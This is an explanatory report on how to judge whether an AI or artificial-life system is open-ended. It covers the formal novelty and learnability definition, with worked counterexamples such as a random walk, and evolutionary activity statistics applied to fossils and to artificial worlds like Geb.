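# Judging whether an AI system is open-ended: criteria, measurements and who decides

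## Setting up the question: what is judged, and by whom

An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new and that someone can learn from. Biological evolution is the usual example, and human science and technology are others. The idea comes from artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software, machines and chemistry, and AI researchers have since taken it up. Neither field has an agreed test for open-endedness, and people also disagree about who should decide whether a given system is open-ended.

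Suppose a laboratory has run an automated research system for a year. The system has produced several hundred results, most of them correct and a few useful, and the laboratory must decide whether to pay for a second year. Someone has to judge whether the system will keep producing new results or is recombining old ones. The number of results won't settle this, because a system with few new results left to produce can have the same first-year total as one with many.

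On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated work on 372 open mathematical problems, out of about 4,000 that it had posed to its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and that 42% came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. These figures show how much the model solved and how much of that work a machine has checked, but they don't show whether a fifth or tenth batch would contain ideas that the first did not.

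Two evaluations examined the ideas themselves. *TasteVal* (2026) sorted 540 experiments proposed by 18 AI models into four classes, from "Tuned" (following an existing recipe) to "Invented". It found no "Invented" experiments, even among about 1,600 more from the most successful runs. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions by AI research agents and found that they mostly combined established techniques. The few novel solutions applied familiar components using an insight specific to the task. In both evaluations, the agents were trying to improve a score on set tasks, which may not require new ideas, and *Beyond Final Scores* limits its conclusion to that setting.

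The judge's work also gets harder as a run goes on. *NOVA* (2026) models discovery as a loop in which an AI model proposes candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and the model retrains on the accepted ones. As the easy discoveries run out, genuine candidates become rarer, so the tolerable rate of false acceptances falls too. For example, a verifier that wrongly passes one bad candidate in a hundred does little harm while half of all candidates are genuine, but once only one in a thousand is genuine, it passes about ten bad candidates for every genuine one.

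### Where the idea came from

Researchers have run experiments in digital evolution since the 1950s. *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues on a 2015 workshop in York, describes open-endedness as a central concern of artificial life from those first experiments onward. The phrase "open-ended evolution" came later. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) follows the philosopher Mark Bedau in tracing it to work by Lindgren in 1991 and by Thomas Ray in 1996. Ray built Tierra, one of the best-known artificial worlds, in which pieces of computer code evolve.

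Researchers were puzzled that life on Earth has gone on generating new forms for about four billion years, while simulated evolution comes to a halt. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* frames this as the question of what artificial life systems are missing. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) gives part of an answer. An evolutionary algorithm, which copies candidate solutions with small changes and selects among them, typically runs for a couple of days and then either converges on a solution or gets stuck. Even algorithms designed to diverge eventually stop producing much that is new, because their domains are small. Once a search has reached every place in a maze, there is little left to find. In nature, solutions create new problems. Trees were one way of surviving, and they made the giraffe's way possible. The paper concludes that the highest degree of open-endedness requires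 a system to generate new problems along with new solutions.

Researchers agreed on the puzzle but not on what would count as solving it. Among the definitions that Soros and colleagues collect, one from 1999 requires that components keep evolving new forms and never settle at an optimum, while one from 2008 requires the possibility of an indefinite increase in complexity. A system could meet the first definition without meeting the second. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, settles for an informal definition, in which "new, surprising, and sometimes more complex organisms continue to appear". He describes the field's holy grail as a simulation so interesting that the researcher is unwilling to switch it off, a standard that depends entirely on the researcher's interest.

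The York workshop concluded that there are several kinds of open-ended evolution, and Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) report in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* that no single test covers them. They offer four provisional categories, the first of which is the ongoing generation of "interesting" new kinds of entities and interactions. They concede that "interesting" makes this category vague and subjective. But without that word, or some other condition on which differences matter, the category would include a very simple model they cite, by Hintze, which keeps generating new entities that are all statistically much alike.

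The term reached AI research as people separated it from simulated worlds and then from evolution. One step was novelty search, an algorithm by Lehman and Stanley that selects candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. In tests on simulated two-legged robots, it produced better walkers on average than a search that rewarded walking. It needed no miniature ecosystem and could run on almost any problem. By 2020, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman) was using the term "open-ended search" regardless of the underlying algorithm. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) then proposed a definition for any system that produces a sequence of things. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) points out that this definition is behavioural, because it concerns a system's output relative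 to an observer and not the mechanism that produces it.

### The basic terms

This report largely uses the vocabulary of Hughes and colleagues, who illustrate it with a research student reading another laboratory's papers. The laboratory is the system, and each paper is an artifact, meaning one item in the sequence the system produces. In other cases, the artifacts might be programs, proofs, organisms or game-playing strategies. The student is the observer, who learns from the papers already published and predicts what the next ones will contain. An observer can also be a group, an algorithm or an AI model.

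Before opening a new paper, the student could write down what it will probably report. The loss measures how wrong that prediction was. It also determines what counts as interesting, because it covers only the features the observer is trying to predict. If the student cares about methods but not fonts, a surprising method will increase the loss and a surprising font will not. The observer must fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise the student could ignore the papers, invent a private line of research and credit the laboratory with it.

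Under this definition, the laboratory is open-ended for the student if its papers are both novel and learnable. They are novel if, for a student who stopped learning today, there would always be later papers that are harder to predict. They are learnable if reading more of the earlier papers makes a later one easier to predict.

Every real observer stops watching at some point, so a verdict also needs a horizon, the length of time it is claimed to cover. A student with three years of funding can report on three years of a laboratory's papers, but it is a much larger claim to say that the laboratory will remain open-ended forever.

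Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer as well as the system. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. The system is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs both new and learnable. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs, or for an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace, who finds nothing new in them.

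Open-ended systems are different from open-ended tasks and open-source software. An open-ended question or task, such as an instruction to write a poem, has more than one right answer. A program could respond to that instruction forever with minor variations on a single poem without being open-ended, and a system that proves theorems may be open-ended even though every statement it tackles is either true or false. Open-source software has code that others may inspect, change and reuse. *When Openness Fails* (2025) discusses openness in AI in this sense, as a matter of transparency, adaptability and reusability. A company could publish all the code of a system that soon stops producing anything new, or keep the code of an open-ended system secret.

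### Three candidates for the reference

The reference is the observer or formal criterion whose verdict people take to settle the question. There are three main candidates.

One reason to have people judge open-endedness is that AI researchers want artifacts that are valuable to individuals and to society. Hughes and colleagues call humans the pre-eminent class of observers for this reason. Another is that people know the context that makes an invention useful. As Stanley and his co-authors remark, gears on a bicycle look like an innovation only if there are hills and someone wants to climb them.

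A formal criterion is useful because anyone can apply it to the same data and get the same answer, and because mathematicians can prove theorems about it. Some criteria also do not need an outside observer. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, measure how much information about an environment an agent needs to reach a given reward. They object that endless novel and learnable behaviour need not make an agent better at anything.

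An AI model can read far more artifacts than a panel of people, at lower cost, and its training on human writing gives it some information about what people find interesting. Many automated research pipelines already use a language model to check whether an idea is new, and the result helps determine which ideas receive computing time. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), which audits seven such checks, notes that human annotators often disagree about novelty too, so an AI model's mistakes need to be compared with human judgments that are themselves inconsistent.

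These candidates overlap. The definition by Hughes and colleagues does not specify the observer, who can be a person or an AI model. Once someone has chosen the observer, whether the system is open-ended can be measured. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all reasonable observers would reach the same verdict. If they would, the choice of observer would matter much less.

### Why the verdict matters

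For the laboratory in the example, a year's budget depends on the answer. Hughes and colleagues think much more depends on it. They define a superhuman AI as one that can accomplish a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, and they argue that it would have to create and correct its own knowledge, because a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to contain what it needs. If they are right, any superhuman AI would be open-ended, and a sound judgment that a general-purpose system is open-ended would be evidence that it has one of the necessary ingredients. Open-endedness would not be enough by itself, since they count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as open-ended for human observers even though it can only play Go.

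Other researchers see open-endedness as a hazard. Ecoffet and colleagues asked in 2020 whether anyone can predictably control a system whose purpose is to be creative. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) adopt the definition by Hughes and colleagues and argue that open-endedness itself makes a system harder to predict and control. Hughes and colleagues also devote part of their paper to such risks. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis, and both need a way to tell which systems are open-ended.

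### The choices a judge makes

Anyone who gives a verdict on the year-old research system has to make five choices, whether or not they state them.

1. The artifacts. The judge could examine finished papers, the experiments behind them or successive versions of the system itself. Hughes and colleagues, for instance, judge AlphaGo by the sequence of strategies it developed in training. The choice can hide what matters most: at the York workshop David Ackley warned that someone who fixes the units of interest beforehand will miss the appearance of a new kind of unit.

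2. The criterion. Growing complexity, lasting adaptation, surprise that an observer can learn from and useful information are different things to measure, and one run can do well on one of them and badly on another.

3. The observer. An expert in the field, a newcomer and an AI model start with different knowledge and learn at different speeds. A judge who reports a verdict without naming the observer has left out half of it. A criterion that needs no observer removes this choice, but its designer has then decided what counts.

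4. The horizon. "The system will produce new results for another year" and "the system will never run out" need very different evidence. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets their definition up to a stated time, and infinitely open-ended if it does so on any timescale.

5. What follows from the verdict. If the laboratory only wants to know whether to renew the budget, a wrong "yes" costs it a year of computing. If it would also relax its supervision of a system that it believes has run out of new ideas, a wrong "no" could be the more dangerous mistake. The judge needs to know which decision the verdict will serve before deciding how much evidence is enough.

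## Testing for novelty and learnability with a fixed observer

Hughes and colleagues wrote their definition so that people could check whether a system meets it, either by proving theorems about the system or by measuring how well an observer predicts its output. The definition compares predictions that one observer makes at different times, and whether a system qualifies depends heavily on the details of that comparison.

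### The two conditions

A system produces artifacts X_1, X_2, X_3 and so on. The observer updates a statistical model of the system after each artifact. The loss ℓ(t,T) measures how badly the observer predicts artifact X_T after seeing only the first t artifacts. If a student has read the first ten of a laboratory's papers, ℓ(10,20) is the student's error in predicting the twentieth. Many systems involve chance, so the conditions use the expected loss, E[ℓ(t,T)], which a judge could estimate by running identical copies of the system and averaging the losses.

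The system is novel for the observer if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]

where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". Suppose the observer stops learning at time t. Whichever later artifact X_T the judge picks, there must be a still later one, X_T′, that this observer would predict worse. Not every artifact has to be harder than the one before, so a novel system can have dull stretches.

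The system is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]

Learnability requires that, for any artifact and any two earlier times, the observer predicts the artifact better from the later time. This condition is strict, since a single paper that did not improve the student's prediction of some later paper would break it.

The losses fit into a grid with a row for each t and a column for each T. Novelty requires that every entry have a larger one somewhere to its right in the same row, and learnability requires that the entries in each column shrink from top to bottom. The system is open-ended for the observer if and only if both conditions hold. The loss must be fixed in advance and must treat predictions and artifacts the same way.

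Either condition can fail because of the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone who reads increasingly complex Wikipedia articles. At first each article helps with later ones, but once the reader's memory is full, reading new articles makes them forget old ones. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder than before, so learnability fails even though the connections between the articles haven't changed.

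The observer in the novelty condition is frozen at time t. Hughes and colleagues relate this to an idea of the economist George Shackle, who in 1949 proposed asking how much an outcome would surprise a person if they still saw the world as they see it now. To establish novelty, a judge therefore needs the predictions that the student would have made in the first year about all the later papers, not the student's yearly reports of how surprising the latest paper was.

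This is easy to overlook in practice. *ROTATE* (2025) describes a method for training an agent to cooperate with teammates it has never met, and argues that the method is open-ended under this definition. The agent is the observer, and the artifacts are the teammates the method generates one after another. The loss is the agent's cooperative regret, which is how much better a teammate would score with its ideal partner than with the agent. According to the paper, the method guarantees novelty because it generates each new teammate to maximise the current agent's regret.

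That argument doesn't establish the condition. Later teammates are hard for later agents, but the condition is about the agent as it was at time t. The construction may even count against novelty, because the method designs the next teammate to be as hard as possible for the agent at time t. If the search for that teammate succeeded completely and regret were its only goal (it also rewards competent teammates), no later teammate could be harder for that agent. The evidence for learnability is better but indirect, since it comes from learning curves on a separate set of test teammates. To test novelty, the researchers could save copies of the agent during training and pair each copy with all the teammates that came after it.

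### The noisy television

The standard problem for any definition based on surprise is a television showing static. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe how a learning system whose reward is its own prediction error gets stuck watching the static, which is always unpredictable but contains nothing to learn. Prediction error doesn't distinguish uncertainty that learning can reduce from randomness that it can't.

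In the analysis by Hughes and colleagues, ordinary static is learnable but fails on novelty. The observer gradually learns how the noise is distributed, and after that no artifact is harder to predict than any other. The novelty test therefore rules static out, though researchers sometimes credit learnability with this. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026), for example, describes learnability as an addition that keeps a search for novelty from confusing noise with new behaviour.

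In a simple example that is not in the paper, each artifact is a brightness value drawn independently from one distribution with variance 1 (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The observer predicts the average of the t values seen so far, and the loss is the squared error. The expected loss is then 1 + 1/t, where the 1 comes from the new value's own randomness and the 1/t from the error in the estimated average. After ten values the loss is 1.1, and after a hundred it is 1.01. The static is learnable because the loss falls as the observer sees more, but it is not novel because, after any given number of observations, the expected loss is the same for every future artifact.

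The learnability criterion excludes a different television, one on which someone with a remote control keeps switching to a new, arbitrary distribution of noise. Hughes and colleagues say that the observer may experience novelty with every change of channel. But the old channels give no information about the next one, so a longer history doesn't generally improve the observer's predictions, and the criterion isn't met.

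They are right to say "may", because novelty could fail as well. If the remote control picked each channel at random from the same distribution, the expected loss would be equal for all artifacts after the next change. To satisfy the formal condition, the channels would have to become harder to predict over time, not just be different.

### An earlier definition that asks only for new tokens

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) had proposed a much weaker criterion in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. It applies to a process that generates tokens, which can be anything from observations to goals. An observer considers the process open-ended if, at any time, it will later generate a token that is new to that observer. The observer can be a person who judges novelty without giving reasons or an algorithm with an explicit measure of it.

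The definition is deliberately minimal. Earlier proposals had combined several properties, such as autonomy, curiosity and the ability to form abstractions, which made it hard to say what was specific to open-ended learning. The definition implies that an open-ended process must generate infinitely many distinct tokens, because another new token always lies ahead.

Many uninteresting processes keep producing something new. Sigaud and colleagues give two examples: an agent whose goal is to count to N, with N growing forever, and an agent that aims for ever higher speeds, which approach its top speed but never reach it. Both are open-ended for an observer who accepts any difference as new. They suggest using observers who demand "substantially" new tokens, or requiring the process to generate new spaces of goals as well as new goals. They concede that a process could also vary its goal spaces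 in trivial ways. They say the main limitation of their definition is that it doesn't imply any progress in the agent's performance.

Hughes and colleagues regard their definition as related to this one but more precise. They call an artifact new when it is unpredictable under a model the observer has learned from earlier artifacts. This excludes static, which an undemanding observer might otherwise accept as new because no two frames are identical.

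Whether the definition also excludes counting depends on how well the observer learns. An observer who always predicts the last number seen, t, has a squared loss of (T−t)² on a later number T. That loss grows for later numbers and shrinks as the observer sees more, so counting is open-ended for this observer. An observer who has noticed that the numbers go up by one has zero loss on every number, so counting is not novel to them. It seems reasonable to blame the first result on a poor observer. A stronger objection to the definition would be a dull process that qualified as open-ended even for an observer who predicted as well as anyone could.

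### A random walk passes

The calculations from here on are this report's own. A random walk starts at zero and at each step adds a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1, such as +1 or −1 chosen by a coin toss. The artifacts are the walk's successive positions, and the loss is again the squared error.

The best prediction of any future position is the last position seen, because the remaining steps average out to zero. The error in that prediction is the sum of the T−t steps still to come. The steps are independent, so their variances add up, and the expected loss is

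E[ℓ(t,T)] = T − t

An observer who stops learning at step 10 has an expected loss of 10 for step 20 and 20 for step 30. The loss keeps growing for later steps, so the walk is novel. An observer who watches until step 15 has an expected loss of only 5 for step 20. Watching longer always lowers the loss for a given future step, so the walk is learnable. Both conditions hold for every choice of times, so the walk is open-ended by the definition.

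A better observer wouldn't change this verdict, because no other method predicts a random walk with lower expected squared loss. But the walk only drifts aimlessly, much as a program would if it kept making small random changes to a design without selecting among them. The coin-toss walk also keeps returning to every position, so many of its supposedly novel artifacts are repeats.

The walk is learnable only because the observer gets closer to the artifact. Watching until step 15 helps the observer predict step 20 because fewer steps remain, not because it has learned anything about how the walk moves. If the distance stays at 10 steps, the expected loss is 10 whether the observer predicts step 20 from step 10 or step 100 from step 90, so the 80 extra observations don't improve the prediction.

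Repairing the definition by requiring the loss at a fixed distance to fall over time would be unfair to an observer in a field that is getting harder. A physics student might learn a great deal and still predict papers ten places ahead no better than before, because the papers have become more difficult.

Another check is to compare an observer who has seen the whole history with one who has seen only the latest artifact. On the random walk, they do equally well. If two students compared this way did equally well on a laboratory's work, the judge would have reason to suspect drift, but not proof of it, because the latest version of a piece of software can contain everything worth knowing from the earlier versions.

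### A process that never goes anywhere also passes

The random walk can at least wander arbitrarily far from its starting point. The next process can't, in any useful sense. Each value is half the previous value plus fresh noise with variance 1:

X_T = 0.5·X_(T−1) + noise

The process is stationary, meaning its long-run statistics stay the same. If the noise is normally distributed, about 95% of the values lie between −2.3 and 2.3, however long the process runs.

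The best prediction of a future value is the last value seen, halved once for each step between them. The error contains all of the most recent noise, half of the noise before that, a quarter of the noise before that, and so on. Squaring and adding these shares gives an expected loss of 1 at a gap of one step, 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 at two steps and 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 1.3125 at three. As the gap grows, the loss rises towards 4/3, or about 1.333.

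| Gap between last artifact seen and artifact predicted | Expected loss, random walk | Expected loss, stationary process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.3125 |
| 10 | 10 | just under 1.3334 |
| Growing without end | grows without limit | approaches 1.3333… |

The stationary process passes both tests. A larger gap always means a larger loss, so a harder artifact always lies ahead, and seeing more of the process always narrows the gap. But the increases in loss soon become tiny. The expected loss at a gap of 11 steps exceeds the loss at 10 steps by less than one millionth. Detecting that difference by averaging over copies of the system would take trillions of copies. The novelty condition sets no minimum size for an increase, so one too small to measure counts as much as a large one.

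Even a lamp with only two states, on and off, can be novel and learnable. Suppose it switches each minute with a probability of one in four. The observer predicts the probability that the lamp will be on, and the loss is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counting "on" as 1 and "off" as 0. The expected loss is 0.1875 one minute ahead, about 0.234 two minutes ahead and about 0.246 three minutes ahead, and it keeps rising towards 0.25 for later minutes.

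The lamp is not open-ended by the definition of Sigaud and colleagues, because it can't generate infinitely many distinct tokens. Since the lamp passes the newer test, the newer definition is not just a stricter version of the older one. Static can pass the older test but fail the newer one. A judge could exclude both the lamp and static by requiring infinitely many distinct artifacts as well as novelty and learnability, but the random walk would still pass.

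### Requiring the loss to grow without limit

An obvious way to strengthen novelty is to require that, for an observer who stops learning at any time t, the expected loss eventually exceeds every number K:

∀t, ∀K, ∃T > t: E[ℓ(t,T)] > K

This excludes the stationary process, whose loss never exceeds 4/3, and the lamp, whose loss never exceeds 1/4. The random walk still qualifies because, for any whole number K, the position K + 1 steps ahead has an expected loss of K + 1. Requiring each increase to have some fixed minimum size would have the same effect, since enough such increases add up to more than any limit.

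A judge who adopted the stronger condition would also have to give up many natural measures of loss, including some that are easy to interpret, because they have a maximum. If the observer predicts whether a game-playing program will win, or the judge scores predictions as right or wrong, the average loss can't grow forever, so no system could pass. Hughes and colleagues themselves discuss an observer who models win rates in Go.

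In a discussion of safety, Sheth and colleagues use their restatement of the novelty condition to argue that open-ended systems are intrinsically unpredictable. They write that as novelty accumulates, future outputs increasingly diverge from earlier ones. But the stationary process satisfies their condition while staying within the same range forever. The condition guarantees only that some later artifact is less predictable, perhaps by a negligible amount. Their conclusion may well be right about the AI agents they have in mind, but it needs a stronger premise than the formal definition provides.

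### Whether the variants do better

Hughes and colleagues describe their definition as one of several possible versions, much as mathematics has several useful notions of convergence. They consider strict learnability impractical and suggest replacing it with a condition on probabilities:

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: P(ℓ(t′,T) ≥ ℓ(t,T)) < δ

In words, seeing more artifacts should seldom make a prediction worse. The small number δ sets how often this may happen. The paper leaves open whether δ should be constant or depend on the three times.

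That choice matters. The formula compares losses in a single run, not averages over many runs, so chance can affect the result. In a random walk with normally distributed steps, an observer at step 15 predicts step 20 better on average than an observer at step 10 does. But the walk may drift back towards its position at step 10, and in about 35% of runs the observer at step 15 has the larger error. If the later observer has seen only one more step than the earlier one and the artifact they are predicting is many steps ahead, the probability approaches 50%.

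So the random walk fails this version for every constant δ below one half, but many worthwhile systems would probably fail too. Reading one additional paper rarely helps a student much in predicting a paper fifty places later, and the chance that it improves that particular prediction is close to one half. If δ may depend on the times, the judge can allow for this, but then the random walk can pass again.

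Another version uses compression instead of prediction. The observer encodes each artifact as a string of zeros and ones, using the artifacts it has already seen to shorten the string. Similarly, a student might describe a new paper to a colleague as last year's method applied to new data, if both have read last year's paper. The system is novel if, for a fixed history, there is always a later artifact that needs a longer description. It is learnable if a longer history makes the description of the same artifact shorter.

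The description may leave out some detail, as long as the error stays below a set threshold. To avoid depending on one threshold, Hughes and colleagues suggest using the whole curve of description length against allowed error. They offer several ways to compare two curves, such as by the area under each. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the compression version is equivalent to the original under suitable conditions.

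Compression doesn't change the verdicts, at least on average. For a random walk with normal steps, recorded to a fixed precision, each doubling of the gap adds about half a bit to the length of the ideal description, so the length grows slowly but without limit. For the stationary process, describing even the most distant value takes only about a fifth of a bit more than describing the next one. The random walk therefore passes even if unlimited growth is required, while the stationary process passes only if it isn't.

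Herrmann and Schmidhuber use compression differently, in a way that does separate drift from discovery. They count the bits needed to describe all the data so far and the observer's model. A new artifact is most interesting if it reveals a pattern that shortens the description of the earlier data. Once an observer knows how a random walk or the stationary process works, each new step adds the same number of bits and never shortens the description of earlier ones. This criterion differs from learnability, though, because it depends on whether an artifact improves the observer's understanding, not on whether it makes the next prediction more accurate.

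Because a judge can only estimate expected losses, Hughes and colleagues also propose subtracting an estimate of the irreducible randomness from each loss, which could help. For the random walk, the result depends on what "irreducible" means. If it means everything that no observer could have foreseen at time t, the entire loss is irreducible, so subtracting it leaves zero everywhere and both simple processes fail. If it means only the randomness that remains just before the artifact appears, the judge subtracts 1 from each loss, and both processes still pass.

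The first reading gives the better verdicts on these two processes but would be hard to accept in general. Biological evolution, the example that the definition should fit best, depends on chance mutations. If a judge removed all the surprise that comes from chance, much of evolution's novelty would go too.

### Whether a better choice of loss solves the problem

Hughes and colleagues could reply that the random walk passes only because the observer chose to predict something dull, since the choice of loss determines what counts as interesting.

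The reply partly works. If the observer predicts the size of each step instead of the position, the walk is neither novel nor learnable. The steps are independent, so the expected squared loss is 1 for every step, no matter how much of the walk the observer has seen. A similar change excludes the stationary process.

But the observer has to choose the loss in advance, and preferring steps to positions would require already knowing that the positions only drift. A judge who changed the loss after noticing the drift in a run would break that rule.

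Predicting steps in every case would not help either. Suppose a research system's best score rises by one point per step on average, with random variation of variance 1. An observer who knows this predicts the current score plus one point for each step to come. The expected loss is T−t for the score and 1 for the steps, exactly as in the aimless walk. With either loss, a system that improves steadily gets the same verdict as one that wanders, because the loss measures prediction error and the two systems are equally hard to predict.

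An observer could choose a more elaborate loss, such as one that gives more weight to errors about valuable artifacts. That might distinguish the two systems, but the observer would first have to decide which artifacts are valuable, and the definition includes no criterion for this. Herrmann and Schmidhuber raise the same problem about measuring interest by learning progress. They write that whether the measure is reasonable depends on the objective, and that not every objective is rich enough for open-ended learning.

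Agreement among observers wouldn't settle whether a system is open-ended either. Hughes and colleagues suggest that reasonable observers might be those whose predictions come to resemble Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours simple ones. Such observers would eventually agree on which systems are open-ended. But they would also come to make nearly the same predictions about the random walk, and with a squared loss on its positions they would agree that it passes the test.

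### Objections in the literature

Zhu and Van Roy make the published objection closest to these examples, that novel and learnable behaviour need not improve an agent's performance. They state this in general terms without a worked counterexample, but a policy whose settings follow a random walk would be one. Sigaud and colleagues had already noted that their own definition lacked a link to performance, and adding learnability didn't provide one.

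Momennejad and Raileanu object that these definitions are based only on what a system produces. They argue that an agent may accumulate skills and reuse them in similar situations without being able to take them apart and recombine them. They define open-endedness as the capacity to search everything that can be generated from a minimal set of basic operations and rules for combining them. The results must include solutions across different worlds. They count something as interesting if it expands what can be generated, either as a new basic operation or as a new way of using old ones.

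An unlimited range of results would not exclude drift here either, since adding one and subtracting one can generate every whole number. The definition is demanding because it requires the same operations to solve problems in different worlds. To apply it, a judge has to find out which operations a system uses internally. For an outside observer who sees only the artifacts, that is much harder than recording and scoring predictions.

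*Beyond Fixed Representations* also looks inside the system, but treats the two kinds of definition as complementary. According to the paper, a system keeps producing novel and learnable artifacts by expanding the space of representations it can use. A random walk along a line never expands that space, because every position is the same kind of number as the last. A judge who suspected drift could therefore look for new kinds of representation, if the system's developers allowed access to its internals.

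## Counting lasting novelty in an evolving population

A random walk passes the prediction test because prediction error doesn't distinguish drift from discovery. To control for drift, artificial life researchers pair the evolving system with a copy in which survival is purely random, and they count only heritable variants that last longer in the real system than in the copy. Nobody has to predict anything or judge what is interesting, but the method requires a population with births and deaths, and a record of which variants were present at each moment.

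Bedau and Packard proposed the idea behind evolutionary activity statistics in 1992. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, adapted it to work on fossils as well as software. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, added a measure of new adaptations and a scheme for sorting systems into classes.

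### From counters to a class

The researcher first chooses the components to count, such as genes, whole genotypes or families of species. An innovation is the arrival of a new component. A component that helps its carriers survive tends to stay in the population, so its age is a rough measure of its success.

Each component i has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists:

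Δ_i(t) = 1 if component i exists at time t, and 0 otherwise

a_i(t) = Δ_i(0) + Δ_i(1) + … + Δ_i(t) if component i exists at time t, and 0 otherwise

The number a_i(t) is the component's activity. For the whole system, diversity, D(t), is the number of components present, total activity, A_cum(t), is the sum of their activities, and mean activity is A_cum(t)/D(t).

Some components last a long time by luck, so the researcher also needs a shadow run. Whenever a creature is born in the real system, a randomly chosen creature in the shadow reproduces, and whenever one dies, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies too. The mutation rate is the same in both, but no variant in the shadow can survive by being better adapted. The researcher subtracts the shadow's activity from the real system's.

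The last statistic, new activity, covers components that have only recently proved themselves:

A_new(t) = (1/D(t)) × the sum of a_i(t) over components with a_0 ≤ a_i(t) ≤ a_1

The lower limit a_0 should exclude components that could have lasted by chance, and the upper limit a_1 should exclude old successes. Bedau and his co-authors set the limits narrowly around the activity level that was equally common in the real run and the shadow.

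The long-term trends then decide the class:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2: bounded adaptive activity | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3: unbounded adaptive activity | unbounded | positive | bounded |

A statistic f(t) is "unbounded" here if its highest value so far, divided by t, stays above zero as t goes to infinity, so its record has to grow at least in proportion to time. Diversity that grew as the square root of time would therefore count as bounded, even though it would eventually pass every fixed limit.

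### A count by hand

Suppose a researcher takes five snapshots of a small population and finds four components.

| Component | Present at snapshots | Activity at snapshot 5 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| Q | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| R | 3 | 0 |
| S | 4, 5 | 2 |

At snapshot 5 the diversity is 3, because R has died out. The total activity is 5 + 4 + 2 = 11, and the mean is 11/3, or about 3.67.

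Suppose the shadow run ends with four components whose activities are 2, 1, 1 and 1, for a total of 5 and a mean of 1.25. Subtracting these from the real run's figures leaves a total of 6 and a mean of about 2.42. The shadow run has more components than the real run, which is common because no successful variant in the shadow crowds out the others.

No shadow component rose above 2, so the researcher might set the band for new activity from 3 to 4. Only Q falls inside that band. S may have survived by luck, and P is an old success. New activity is therefore 4/3, or about 1.33. Five snapshots are far too few to show a trend, so the researcher couldn't yet assign a class.

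The laboratory could in principle apply the same count to its automated research system. The components might be methods, and the shadow would be a copy of the system that chose at random which earlier results to build on. But a published method never disappears from the record, so the laboratory would have to count a method as present only while the system was still using it. It would also have to pay to run the shadow.

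### Fossils and artificial worlds

In 1997 Bedau and colleagues compared two artificial worlds with the fossil record. In Evita, short programs copy themselves on a grid, and the only way to do better is to copy faster. In Bugs, agents feed on tiny patches of food and evolve rules for moving around them. The fossil data came from two catalogues, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and one of 3,358 families of marine animals.

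Both artificial worlds improved early and then stalled. Most of Evita's faster programs appeared at the very beginning, and Bugs produced at least three major innovations in the first fifth of its run. After that, equally good variants replaced one another at random. In the fossil record, total activity and diversity rose faster than linearly from the Cambrian explosion onward, despite mass extinctions.

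Organisms in Evita and Bugs cannot hunt, cooperate or communicate, so the next study used a richer model, John Holland's Echo, in which agents fight, trade and mate. Bedau and colleagues tested the full workable range of mutation rates, interaction frequencies and resources needed to stay alive. Every setting fell into class 1 or class 2. The fossil record fell into class 3, and they suspected that no existing artificial system did.

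The evidence that the artificial worlds failed is stronger than the evidence that the fossil record belongs in class 3. Life on Earth has no shadow run, so the researchers assumed that any family that left fossils must have been well adapted. They also acknowledge a bias called the "pull of the present", which arises because there are more recent fossils to study than old ones. That bias would exaggerate the growth in diversity on which the class 3 verdict rests. The 1997 paper adds that the fossil curve resembles the early, rising part of the Bugs curve, so life may not have levelled off yet.

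### Geb passes, and its author doubts the test

Channon's *Passing the ALife test* (2001) reported that Geb was the first artificial system to pass. Geb is a grid of 400 squares with at most one agent in each. An agent's genome contains rules for growing a neural network, which controls when the agent turns, moves, fights or reproduces. Whether an agent survives depends only on what other agents do, not on an outside score.

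Channon ran Geb 20 times. The typical run he describes lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. New activity stayed positive, and total and mean activity grew much faster than in the shadow. Diversity was bounded, as he had expected with so few agents. The 1998 table had no row for this pattern, although a footnote had mentioned the possibility. Channon therefore divided class 3 into 3a (diversity grows), 3b (mean activity grows, as in Geb) and 3c (both grow).

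He then found two faults in the test. The shadow starts out like the real population, but after millions of steps of random selection its components are quite different, so it no longer shows what chance would do to the real ones. The mean is also easy to inflate. If diversity never exceeds 50, a single component that never dies adds at least 1/50 to the mean at every step, even if nothing else lasts.

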